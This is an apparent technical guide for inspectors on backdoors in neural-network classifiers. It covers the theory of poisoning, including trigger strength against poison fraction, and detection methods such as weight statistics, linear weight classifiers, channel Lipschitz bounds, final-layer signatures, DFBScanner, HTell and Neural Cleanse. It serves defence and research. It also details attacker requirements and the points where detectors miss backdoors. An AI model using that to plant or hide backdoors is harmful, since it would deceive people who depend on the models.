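The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and a positive result means class +1. The vector u is the neuron's feature. It selects one direction in the input, and the neuron responds to the square of the input along that direction. Training finds the w, β and c that minimise the squared error.

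The neuron is an ordinary linear classifier when there is no feature learning (β = 0). Feature learning lets it use the square, with u pointing in the direction that best detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik set this direction by hand to keep the mathematics exact. When they trained u with the other parameters by gradient descent, u reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum alignment, so the assumption somewhat favors the attacker.

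The two versions respond differently to the poison when the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes:

- In the linear version, the poisoned points pull w away from the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input has moved a distance α in that direction, so its score falls in proportion to πα × α = πα². To keep this effect constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).
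- In the feature-learning version, training sets β in proportion to πα². The neuron multiplies β by the square of the distance, α², so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. Now α only has to grow as π^(−1/4).

To use one-hundredth as many poisoned samples, an attacker needs a trigger 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger in the linear case, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with feature learning.

Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small π also give absolute values. Suppose the clouds overlap enough to limit clean accuracy to 93%, and the attacker wants an attack success rate of 90%. The required strengths, in standard deviations of the cloud, are:

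| Poisoned share of the source class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 250.7 | 18.8 |

Feature learning makes the highest attack success rate easier to reach but does not raise it. That rate is about 98.5% with or without feature learning.

Clean accuracy hardly changes in either version. The poison shifts the boundary slightly, but the target class gains about as much accuracy as the source class loses, roughly 0.3 percentage points in the example with 1% poison. As with Gu and colleagues' speed-limit signs, per-class accuracy reveals the shift only when compared with that of a network without the backdoor.

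Seddik and Seddik then tested the theory with pairs of classes from three image sets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals; pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST; and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and the spread of each pair and drew 10,000 training points from clouds with those properties. The trigger was the direction in which the images naturally vary most. For poison fractions between 1% and 36%, the required trigger strength followed the two predicted laws closely. These were the attack success rates with 1% poison, in per cent:

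| Data | Strength 1, without feature learning | Strength 1, with | Strength 5, without | Strength 5, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clouds | 8 | 8 | 33 | 70 |
| MNIST | 15 | 97 | 59 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 95 | 25 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33 | 53 | 42 | 99 |

Feature learning helped the attacker, often by a lot, except with the weakest trigger on the synthetic data. It also helped the user, raising clean accuracy from 85% to 97% on MNIST and from 66% to 71% on CIFAR-10, so the classifiers being compared differed in accuracy as well as vulnerability. In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained the same neural network with its features frozen and with its features free to change. The attack on the second version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

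These laws are about feature learning, which is different from having many parameters. The linear classifier and the quadratic neuron can have almost the same number of weights in w, but they differ in whether a feature can turn towards the trigger. If a random feature stays fixed, its typical overlap with the trigger shrinks as 1/√d as the dimension d grows, so in a very large model it hardly responds to the trigger. Some extremely wide networks barely change their features during training and behave like a kernel method, which is unrelated to convolution kernels. On this theory, such a network could need a stronger trigger than a smaller one that learns its features. The result helps explain why modern networks are easy to backdoor, but it doesn't show that surplus weights are the reason.

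### How a convolutional network learns the trigger

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a case closer to the networks an inspector receives. They follow the training of a two-layer convolutional network step by step. In their model, one patch of each image contains a real feature that indicates the class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The K real features are equally common. The attacker replaces a weak-noise patch with the trigger and changes the label.

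Each channel compares its weights with every patch, and the network adds up the responses. Before that, it cubes small responses and divides them by three, so a channel that barely responds to a pattern also learns it slowly at first. As the response grows, learning speeds up. Li and Liu compare this to a race between the trigger and the real features. With n training images, of which m contain the trigger, the network learns the trigger first if

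(trigger strength ÷ feature strength)³ is much larger than n ÷ (m × K).

With 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and 10 real features, the right-hand side is 10,000 ÷ (100 × 10) = 10, so the trigger has to be well over 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2 times as strong as a feature. With 100 real features, the right-hand side falls to 1, because each feature appears in only about 100 images, as many as the trigger. By this measure, a task with more varied images is easier to attack, whereas the capacity argument would suggest that a harder task leaves less room for a backdoor.

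Li and Liu prove that, under their conditions, training on clean data gives high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, while training on poisoned data makes both high. Their condition for a successful attack requires the trigger strength to grow as π^(−1/2), the same rate as in Seddik and Seddik's linear case, even though this network learns features. But the condition is only sufficient, so a weaker trigger might also work.

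Li and Liu's proof assumes over-parameterisation. It requires nP²K to be much smaller than √d, where n is the number of images, P the number of patches per image, K the number of features and d the number of weights in a channel. Taken literally, 1,000 images with 10 patches and 10 features would require far more than 10¹² weights per channel, which no real layer has. The proof relies on the surplus to keep noise from interfering with the features, but Li and Liu do not prove that an attack would fail without the surplus.

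Their experiments are more down to earth. They trained networks on MNIST with different numbers of images and different shares of poison:

| Training images | Poisoned share | Poisoned images | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 85.8 |
| 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 84.3 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 96.3 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 99.3 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 69.0 |

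With 4,000 images or more, the number of poisoned images predicts the attack's success much better than their share of the data does, which fits Manoj and Blum's guarantee. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the network's error fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five passes through the data, as the race explanation predicts.

The last row of the table does not fit the idea that surplus parameters make a backdoor easier to plant. The network trained on 2,000 images has more weights per image than the same network trained on 10,000, yet 200 poisoned images did less damage to it. This is probably because a smaller training set gives the network fewer updates in the same number of passes. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that more weights per image make an attack easier.

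### Backdoors in small and pruned networks

Attackers can backdoor small networks too, so they don't need a large surplus of parameters. Reese and colleagues describe backdoored five-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST and backdoored three-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. The NIST team put backdoors into simulated networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, which sorted dots in a plane into two classes. These tasks are all easy, so even a small network may have capacity left over. Still, an inspector can't treat a low parameter count as evidence that a network is clean.

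Chen and colleagues' pruning experiment is a stronger objection. When they pruned more than 99% of the weights, clean accuracy collapsed well before the backdoor did. In one test, clean accuracy was 11.38%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, while the attack success rate was still 94.49%. They conclude that a backdoor is much more stable under pruning than the main task's features, which suggests that it needs only a few weights.

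The pruned network probably recognises the trigger, although a network that assigned almost every image to the target class would also have a clean accuracy of about 10% and an attack success rate near 100%. Chen and colleagues searched a similarly pruned network for the smallest change that made it classify images of random noise as the target class. If it had classified every image that way, no change would have been needed, but the search found a definite pattern, which worked as a trigger 99.6% of the time. The same search on the unpruned network found a pattern that worked 48.0% of the time.

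At 1% of its weights, the network kept only the backdoor and failed on ordinary images, so a supplier could not deliver it. Chen and colleagues also retrained the network on the poisoned data in every round, so the backdoor did not survive untouched in its original weights, and an inspector without the training data can't repeat the procedure.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can take up very little of a network. Almost any practical network probably has enough spare capacity for one, in which case another million weights would make little difference to planting it. The trigger search worked better after pruning, which is consistent with the other weights helping to hide a backdoor. However, pruning removed the network's ability to do its main task along with the surplus weights, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes improved the search.

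### Do larger networks hide backdoors better?

Spreading a change over many weights makes each part smaller. Suppose the trigger in a linear classifier has to lower the score by 2. If it brightens one unused pixel by 1, the weight for that pixel has to be −2. If it brightens 100 unused pixels by 1 each, weights of −0.02 are enough. Reese and colleagues expect that many subtle changes in a large network can similarly add up to a strong signal. A small network would need larger individual changes, which are easier to notice.

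A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) measured the effect in TrojAI. Their detector calculates statistics from a network's weights, such as averages and extremes, and passes them to a classifier trained on reference models. With the data set and the type of trigger held fixed, its accuracy fell as the networks got larger. Reese and colleagues call the trend plausible but advise caution, for two reasons:

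- A larger network yields more statistics, so the detector has more features to fit. Without more reference models it may overfit, and its accuracy would fall even if the backdoors were no better hidden.
- Networks of different sizes often have different architectures, which are not strictly comparable. Backdoors may leave clearer traces in ResNets than in VGG networks, for example.

To rule these out, someone would have to widen a single architecture step by step, keep the number of statistics constant and supply enough reference models at each size.

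Other TrojAI results show that size is not the only factor, and perhaps not the main one. A linear detector, which weighs individual parameters, reached an AUC of only 0.54 on the five-layer MNIST networks, close to guessing. It reached 0.96 to 1.00 on three much larger architectors that had mostly started from public networks. The MNIST networks had random starts, which scatter the weights. Sorting the weights by value to reduce this scatter raised the MNIST AUC to 0.87, still below the 1.00 for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

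One pair of results, from networks with the same architecture, does fit the capacity argument. A harder task leaves the same network with fewer surplus parameters, so a backdoor should be easier to detect. Without sorting, the linear detector had an AUC of 0.71 on 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on those trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. With sorting, both scores were 1.00. But each task had only 250 labelled networks, a tenth of which served as the test set in each trial, and the image sets differ in more than difficulty.

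The NIST team's tiny simulated networks provide a rough measurement of ordinary variation. For each layer, the team calculated how far its use of on-off patterns departed from even use of all available patterns. For three backdoors, this measure differed between backdoored and clean networks by at least 0.45 for one class and at least 0.70 for the other. For a fourth, on a more complicated spiral of dots, the differences were much smaller. Retraining a clean network from a new random start typically shifted the measure by about 0.46, so ordinary variation was about as large as the smaller effects of the backdoors, even in networks with 48 hidden neurons. The team also had a clean counterpart for every backdoored network, which few inspectors have.

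The NIST team found that information about the classes was spread over several layers, which supports the idea of a diffuse change. But some backdoors leave a concentrated trace. If a trigger works on images of every class, the final-layer weights that lead to the target class often have an unusually large sum. An inspector can look for this in a network of any size.

Of the two claims, the one about finding backdoors has better support, at least for weight analysis. The ICSI measurement and the CIFAR comparison are both consistent with it, and random retraining does produce differences about as large as a backdoor's. The support is still modest because of the confounds. It also may not extend to other methods, since Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks grew larger.

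Theory shows that an attacker needs some spare capacity to plant a backdoor, and in a simple linear setting, more spare capacity makes a trigger easier to choose. None of these experiments varied the size of a real network and found that a larger one could be backdoored with fewer poisoned images or a weaker trigger. An inspector should therefore assume that a small network can contain a backdoor as readily as a large one, and should trust a clean result from weight analysis less when the network is far larger than its task requires.

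## Testing the weights without running the network

Most weight analysis works by comparison. An inspector can't say in advance what a backdoor should do to 11 million numbers. Instead they let a program find out what separates clean reference models from backdoored ones, and apply the result to the suspect. The TrojAI teams that Reese and colleagues describe did this in four steps:

1. They collected the reference models.
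2. They turned each network into a list of features. A network's file stores its weights in blocks called tensors, typically one for a layer's kernels and a few small ones for its constants. A feature can be a single weight or a number that summarises a whole tensor.
3. They trained a classifier on the lists. Many used random forests or gradient boosting, which both combine a large number of small decision trees.
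4. They computed the same features for the suspect and took the classifier's output as its score.

Scoring a suspect network is usually quick. The classifier has learned only from the kinds of backdoor in its reference models, so the choice of those models limits what one can conclude from the score.

### From a kernel tensor to a list of numbers

The simplest features don't depend on where each weight is in its tensor. The ICSI team computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each tensor, along with its skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are). Another TrojAI team used histograms, which count the weights in each range of values. A detector can compute such features for a whole layer or for each channel. Per-channel features are better at catching a change confined to a few channels, but there are far more of them.

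Norms measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested whether backdoored networks have larger norms, as they might because a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. In ResNets from TrojAI's round 11, an image-recognition round from September 2022, the average norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that classifying by them was no better than guessing. But a random forest given the norm of every tensor separately classified 64% of the networks correctly. The backdoors evidently changed the pattern of norms across the tensors, though the paper has no good explanation for it.

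Other features depend on how the weights are arranged in a matrix. The most important are the singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1), of length √2, into (3, 9), of length √90, a stretch by a factor of √45 ≈ 6.7. It turns (1, −1) into (3, −1), a stretch by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2. These are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix stretches any input, and they are its singular values.

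The stable rank combines them with the Frobenius norm:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² ÷ (largest singular value)²

The stable rank here is (9 + 0 + 16 + 25) ÷ 45 ≈ 1.11. A value near 1 means one direction dominates, while a 2×2 matrix that stretches every input equally has a stable rank of 2. A backdoor that adds a strong response in one direction could therefore lower the stable rank of a layer.

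A layer's kernels form a four-dimensional tensor (output channels × input channels × height × width), which a detector must flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. A late ResNet layer becomes a 512 × 4,608 matrix with one row per output channel, or a 262,144 × 9 matrix with one row per kernel. This choice changes the singular values but not the mean or entrywise norms of the weights.

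Suppose a layer has two input channels, two output channels and 1×2 kernels. Both output channels use the kernel (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. Flattening the weights with one row per output channel gives a matrix with two identical rows, (1, 0, 0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 0, and its stable rank is 1 because the output channels are duplicates. With one row per kernel, both singular values are √2 and the stable rank is 2 because the layer contains two different kernels. Either choice is valid, but the inspector has to flatten the suspect network in the same way as the reference models.

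The ICSI detector reached an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues report results, covering malware, text and game-playing agents. It reached only 0.75 in round 13, the object detection round, which was the only one of the seven with ordinary vision networks. That round also took 34 hours to process, mainly because of the number of features and singular values, while each of the others took less than an hour.

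### Why reordering channels scrambles the weights

Consider a network with one input x, two channels and the output

2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, −x).

Suppose a network with two channels has first-layer weights (3, −1) and second-layer weights (2, 5). Swapping the channels changes the weights to (−1, 3) and (5, 2), but the output is the same for every input x. In a convolutional network, a swap moves all the kernels that produce each channel and the kernels in the next layer that take it as input. The channels in a 64-channel layer can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

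Training from a random start puts a network's units in an arbitrary order, so weight number 1,000 in one network doesn't correspond to weight number 1,000 in another, even if both networks do the same job equally well. The order doesn't affect means, histograms or norms. It doesn't affect singular values either, because swapping whole rows or columns of a matrix leaves them unchanged. But a classifier that uses individual weights receives mostly noise.

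One remedy is to sort the values in each tensor. Both versions of the small network then have the weights (−1, 3) and (2, 5). The first feature is always the smallest weight in the tensor, the second is the next smallest, and so on, so the features are comparable across networks. But sorting discards the information about which weights are connected. For example, 5 × max(0, 3x) + 2 × max(0, −x) is a different function from the original but has the same sorted weights.

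A team from SRI International tried to keep more of this information by building classifiers that give the same answer whatever the order of their inputs. A general formula with terms up to the second degree needs N² + N + 1 coefficients for N inputs, which is 13 for three inputs. If the order must not matter, the formula shrinks to

a + b × (sum of the inputs) + c × (sum of their squares) + d × (sum of the inputs)²,

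with four coefficients for any N. The team built neural networks from operations of this kind, including versions for matrices whose rows and columns can both change places.

The method could not fit ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights each into the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the team used raw weights only in a malware round with small networks, where the AUC was 0.80. For image networks, the team used histograms of weights and singular values instead. The AUC was then 0.88 in an object-detection round from August 2022 but only 0.68 in round 11, and the team suspects that the histograms left out too much information. The team also made the classifier ignore the order of the layers so that it could handle unfamiliar architectures, but considers this a strong assumption that may not hold.

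### Linear weight classification

Linear weight classification skips the summaries and uses the weights themselves as features. The question is whether a flat boundary in the space of all weights can separate clean networks from backdoored ones. The detector computes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(v·x + b)),

where x is the list of the suspect's weights and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. Training on the reference models sets v, which holds one coefficient for each weight, and the constant b. If v·x + b comes to 0, then p is 0.5, and if it comes to 2, p is 0.88.

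An architecture can have tens of millions of weights, far too many coefficients to learn from a hundred or so reference models. The detector therefore selects weights in two stages:

- Tensor selection: train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on reference models that were left out, and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC. This prevents a tensor with 20 million weights from crowding out a small one with 64 informative values.
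- Weight selection: compute the AUC of each remaining weight on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights for which |AUC − 0.5| is largest. A weight that is always lower in backdoored networks is as useful as one that is always higher.

Selection on this scale also picks up coincidences. Suppose the inspector compares 10 million weights across 48 clean and 48 backdoored networks, and the weights vary independently and have nothing to do with backdoors. About 1,000 of them will still have an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance. A good fit to the reference models is therefore weak evidence that the test works. The inspector should hold back some reference models, repeat the whole procedure on the rest, including both selection stages, and use the score on the held-back models.

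Two further steps help when all the networks come from one public network, as most of TrojAI's vision networks did. The detector divides each tensor by its standard deviation and subtracts the public network's weights, to emphasize what later training changed. In principle, subtraction alone cannot make the groups easier to separate, because it shifts every network by the same amount, but in practice it made the detector more robust. In round 10, on object detection, it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

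The scores on TrojAI's hidden test networks were excellent in two vision rounds and terrible in a third:

| TrojAI round | AUC, linear | AUC, best competitor | Cross entropy, linear | Cross entropy, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.28 |

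In round 13, the training and test networks had different triggers and came from different distributions. Only one competitor, which used a form of trigger inversion, scored above 0.8. The linear detector's cross entropy was higher, and so worse, than the 0.69 that a detector would score by answering "50%" for every network. The linear detector was therefore often confidently wrong, which is especially worrying because an inspector who looked only at its output would have had no warning.

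The best way for an inspector to find out early whether a detector will fail on a new kind of trigger is to train it on one kind and test it on another. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* ran this test on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST from random initializations, some with a checkerboard trigger and others with a watermark. Detectors trained on one trigger had an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00 on the other when the weights were sorted, and 0.45 to 0.63 when they were not. A new trigger therefore does not always defeat the method, and the paper does not establish which of the differences in round 13 made it fail.

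Sorting can make detection better or worse. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for the small MNIST networks trained from random starts, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for the ResNets of round 11. Those ResNets all started from the same pretrained weights, so their channels were already in the same order and a given weight had much the same role in each network. Sorting removed the information about which weights had changed. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the hidden test networks of the same round. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and describes the usual loss as slight.

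An inspector can find out which case applies by comparing two reference models weight by weight. If the weights are strongly correlated, the networks probably share a starting point, and sorting is unnecessary. If the correlation is close to zero, the inspector should sort.

The method generally needs about 50 reference models for each architecture, although 20 were enough for the sorted Fashion-MNIST networks. An inspector who has far fewer, or who doesn't know where the suspect network came from, needs a test that looks for anomalies within that network.

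### Channels that react too strongly

Each channel acts as a separate function from the image to an output map. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the image that caused it. A channel that detects a small trigger should have a high constant, because altering a few pixels has to change its output a lot. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test that needs neither images nor reference models.

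The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Write σ(W) for the largest singular value of a matrix W. No layer can enlarge a change by more than its own σ, and replacing negative values with zero never enlarges a change. For channel k in layer l, then,

Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(Wₖ) × σ(W⁽¹⁾) × σ(W⁽²⁾) × … × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where Wₖ holds the channel's own kernels and the other matrices hold the weights of the earlier layers. All the channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so a comparison within the layer needs only σ(Wₖ). To compute it, Zheng and colleagues flatten the channel's kernels into a matrix with one row per input channel. This only approximates the true value for a convolution, which would require a much larger matrix. If the layer is followed by batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel, they include the rescaling in the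 weights.

The test flags a channel if σ(Wₖ) is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. Suppose 63 channels have a value of 1 and one has a value of 4. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation 0.37, so with u = 3 the limit is 2.16 and the test flags the odd channel. If eight of the 64 channels have a value of 4 instead, the mean rises to 1.38, the standard deviation to 0.99 and the limit to 4.35, so the test flags nothing. When a layer's channels have only two values, as here, the test with u = 3 misses all the high ones once they make up a tenth of the total. The test therefore suits a backdoor concentrated in a few channels and could miss one spread across many.

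Zheng and colleagues checked the idea on a backdoored 18-layer ResNet by running the same images with and without the trigger. The channels whose output changed most tended to have unusually high bounds. Switching off the flagged channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10 cut the average attack success rate across seven kinds of backdoor from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

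This is strong evidence that the flagged channels carried the backdoors. However, all these networks had a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. A clean network may also have a few channels with high values, so an inspector can't treat one flagged channel as proof.

The choice of threshold, u, is another weakness. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. In a layer of K channels, no value can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of 9 therefore cannot flag any channel in VGG-16's 64-channel layers, where the maximum is 7.9. The results were most sensitive to u for a backdoor planted with correctly labelled images, probably because its channels had less extreme values. An inspector can list the values in each layer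 and look for a clear gap between the highest few and the rest. If the values decrease gradually, the result depends mostly on the choice of u.

### A raised row in the final layer

The final layer of most classifiers has a row of weights for each class. It multiplies the features from the previous layer by these weights and adds them up to get the score for the class. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explain why a backdoor should leave a mark there. With z for the features of a training image, each training step changes the row for class i by

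η × (yᵢ − pᵢ) × z,

where η is the step size, pᵢ is the network's current probability for class i, and yᵢ is 1 if the image has the label i and 0 otherwise. The factor yᵢ − pᵢ is positive only for images labelled i. In an honest network, each row therefore gains from images of its own class and loses from all the others. But the attacker has given the target label to triggered images from every class, so the row for the target class gains from all of them. In many architectures the features are never negative, and these gains push up the row's average.

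To find such a row, Fields and colleagues compute the average of each row and apply Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (highest average − second highest) ÷ (highest average − lowest)

If eight classes have the averages −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.06, then Q = 0.05 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.56. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the test would flag this network and point to the last class as the target.

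Fields and colleagues ran the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI networks. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a colour filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in its table. The signal was also weaker when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data.

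The explanation relies on non-negative features and on a trigger that works on every class. An inspector can check the features from the architecture but cannot check the trigger. If the backdoor affects only stop signs, the target row gains from one extra class and may not stand out. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes a more surprising failure in some networks that learned a backdoor when only their final-layer weights could change. Their attack success rates were above 60%, but the target class's weights showed no major shift. These networks process program code rather than images, but the result suggests that a backdoor can use the final layer without raising a row's average.

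### Two fast detectors from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 look for a wider range of changes at the end of the network. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, introduce DFBScanner, which examines only the weights and constants of the final layer. They start from the condition that a triggered image has to score higher for the target class t than for any other class j:

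(wₜ − wⱼ)·f + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

Here wₜ and wⱼ are the rows for the two classes, bₜ and bⱼ are their constants, f is the features of the image without the trigger, and δ is the change the trigger makes to them. For an ordinary image of class j, the first term is negative, so the other terms have to outweigh it. Training can do this by making wₜ larger, turning it towards δ or raising bₜ. Only some of these changes raise the row's average, so the older test misses the rest.

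DFBScanner computes up to 62 indicators for every class. They include the average, spread and length of the class's row of weights, the constant, the row's similarity to other rows, and how far each of these departs from its typical value in the layer. The detector averages a selected set of indicators into one score per class, and these scores form the network's profile. It flags the network if the cosine similarity between this profile and the average profile of clean networks is too low, and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

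*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that needs no real images and runs only the network's head, the last block that turns features into class scores. HTell feeds random numbers into the head and averages the probabilities for each class. With ten classes, a balanced head would give each class an average of about 0.1. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so more of the random inputs land there. HTell flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold, which was 0.179 in one ten-class test.

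The two papers share several authors, and their benchmarks overlap in image sets, architectures and attacks. The results on the full benchmarks were:

| | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models for calibration (backdoored / clean) | 864 / 160 | 485 / 85 |
| Test networks (backdoored / clean) | 4,320 / 382 | 4,850 / 426 |
| Backdoored networks detected | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 2.1% |
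| Average time per network | 1.05 ms | 12.7 ms |

The abstract of the DFBScanner paper gives a lower false-alarm rate of 0.95%, which comes from a subset with 210 clean networks. The times cover scoring but not training the reference models. DFBScanner ran on an ordinary processor and HTell on a graphics card, although HTell also took 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

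Both detectors did far better than Dixon's test on the final layer, which detected 64% of the backdoored networks in DFBScanner's smaller benchmark and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. In an experiment with various patch triggers, Dixon's test caught all 72 backdoored GoogLeNets but none of the 72 backdoored PreactResNets, a variant of the ResNet. The HTell paper lists PreactResNet among the architectures whose features can be negative, which may explain the difference, because the argument for a raised row assumes that features are never negative.

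In their standard forms, both new detectors rely on reference models. Yu and colleagues used theirs to choose DFBScanner's indicators, clean profile and threshold, and this calibration set contained the same architectures, image sets and attacks as the test set. When they calibrated on a random half of the attacks, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90% to 88%, so the detector does not depend on having seen every attack.

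DFBScanner can also work without a calibrated threshold or clean profile, by flagging the networks in a batch whose profiles differ most from the rest. In tests on batches of mostly clean networks, with one to three backdoored ones for each architecture and image set, it found 104 of the 108 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged at most one clean network on any image set. This method would suit a website that hosts thousands of models, but an inspector with a single network could not use it, because it needs a batch for comparison.

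DFBScanner is weakest on networks that end in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate was 80% for VGG-16 and 66% for a small network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Yu and colleagues believe that the backdoor's effect is diluted across the fully connected layers. On traffic signs, which have 43 classes instead of ten, the rate was above 96% for both architectures. An inspector should therefore give a clean result less weight when a network ends in several fully connected layers and has few classes.

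HTell's accuracy depends on choosing suitable random numbers. It draws them uniformly between 0 and 1 for networks with non-negative features, and from a bell-shaped distribution around zero for most others. The wrong choice lowered the detection rate for PreactResNet from 98% to 57% and raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%. To avoid this, the inspector can pass a few images of random noise through the earlier layers and check whether any of the resulting features are negative. The threshold is harder to set, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration remains difficult for a new architecture.

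The benchmarks were also fairly favourable to the detectors, with images at most 64 pixels wide and usually 10% of the training data poisoned. In a smaller experiment with ResNets of three sizes, HTell caught all 48 backdoored networks at 10% poisoning and 43 of 48 at 1%. In both papers, detection rates fell sharply against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

When either detector flags a network with a single target class, it also identifies that class. The inspector can then check that class first when searching for the trigger, even if the network has 200 classes.

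## Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor has to work on images that the attacker has never seen. The yellow sticker must turn any stop sign into a speed-limit sign, whatever the light or the angle, so the network has to contain a shortcut from nearly any image to the target class. An inspector who can run the network can look for this shortcut without knowing the trigger. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes the network assign almost all of a set of clean images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target, and the change is a reconstruction of the trigger. The inspector can paste this reconstruction onto new images to see whether it works, which they can't do with a score from a weight test.

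### Searching for a small patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this idea into a method that most later searches build on. It describes a trigger with two grids. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows. For each pixel of an image x, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

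Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its original colour, and where it is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's colour. If the mask is 0.2, a pixel with brightness 100 under a pattern with brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

For each candidate target class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

error(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over the clean images. The error is large when the network gives class t a low probability. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of all its values, so a solid 4×4 square has size 16. Without this second term, the search could simply paste a picture of the target class over the whole image. The number λ sets how heavily size counts, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t.

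The mask's values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 so that the program can improve it gradually. At each step, the program calculates how slightly increasing each mask or pattern value would change the total, then adjusts all the values together. Training a network works the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the trigger changes. According to a TrojAI team whose work Reese and colleagues describe, the search works because a backdoored network's output changes slowly around triggered images, so a nearly correct trigger has much the same effect as the real one.

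### Finding the odd mask

The search gives one mask per class, and the inspector has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose a ten-class network has masks of size 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from the median are 77.5, 17.5, 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 22.5, and the median of these distances is 10. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For values that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so Neural Cleanse uses

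anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD).

The smallest mask scores 77.5 ÷ 14.826 ≈ 5.2, well above the threshold of 2. The next smallest scores only 1.2. Unusually large masks don't count, because they only mean a class is hard to reach. The whole network's index is the score of its smallest mask, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out.

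Using medians makes the outlying class easier to detect because its value has little effect on them. With the mean (90.5) and the ordinary standard deviation (26.0), the class with mask size 20 would score only 2.7, because its own small value inflates the standard deviation. The MAD, by contrast, would still be 10 even if that mask had size 1.

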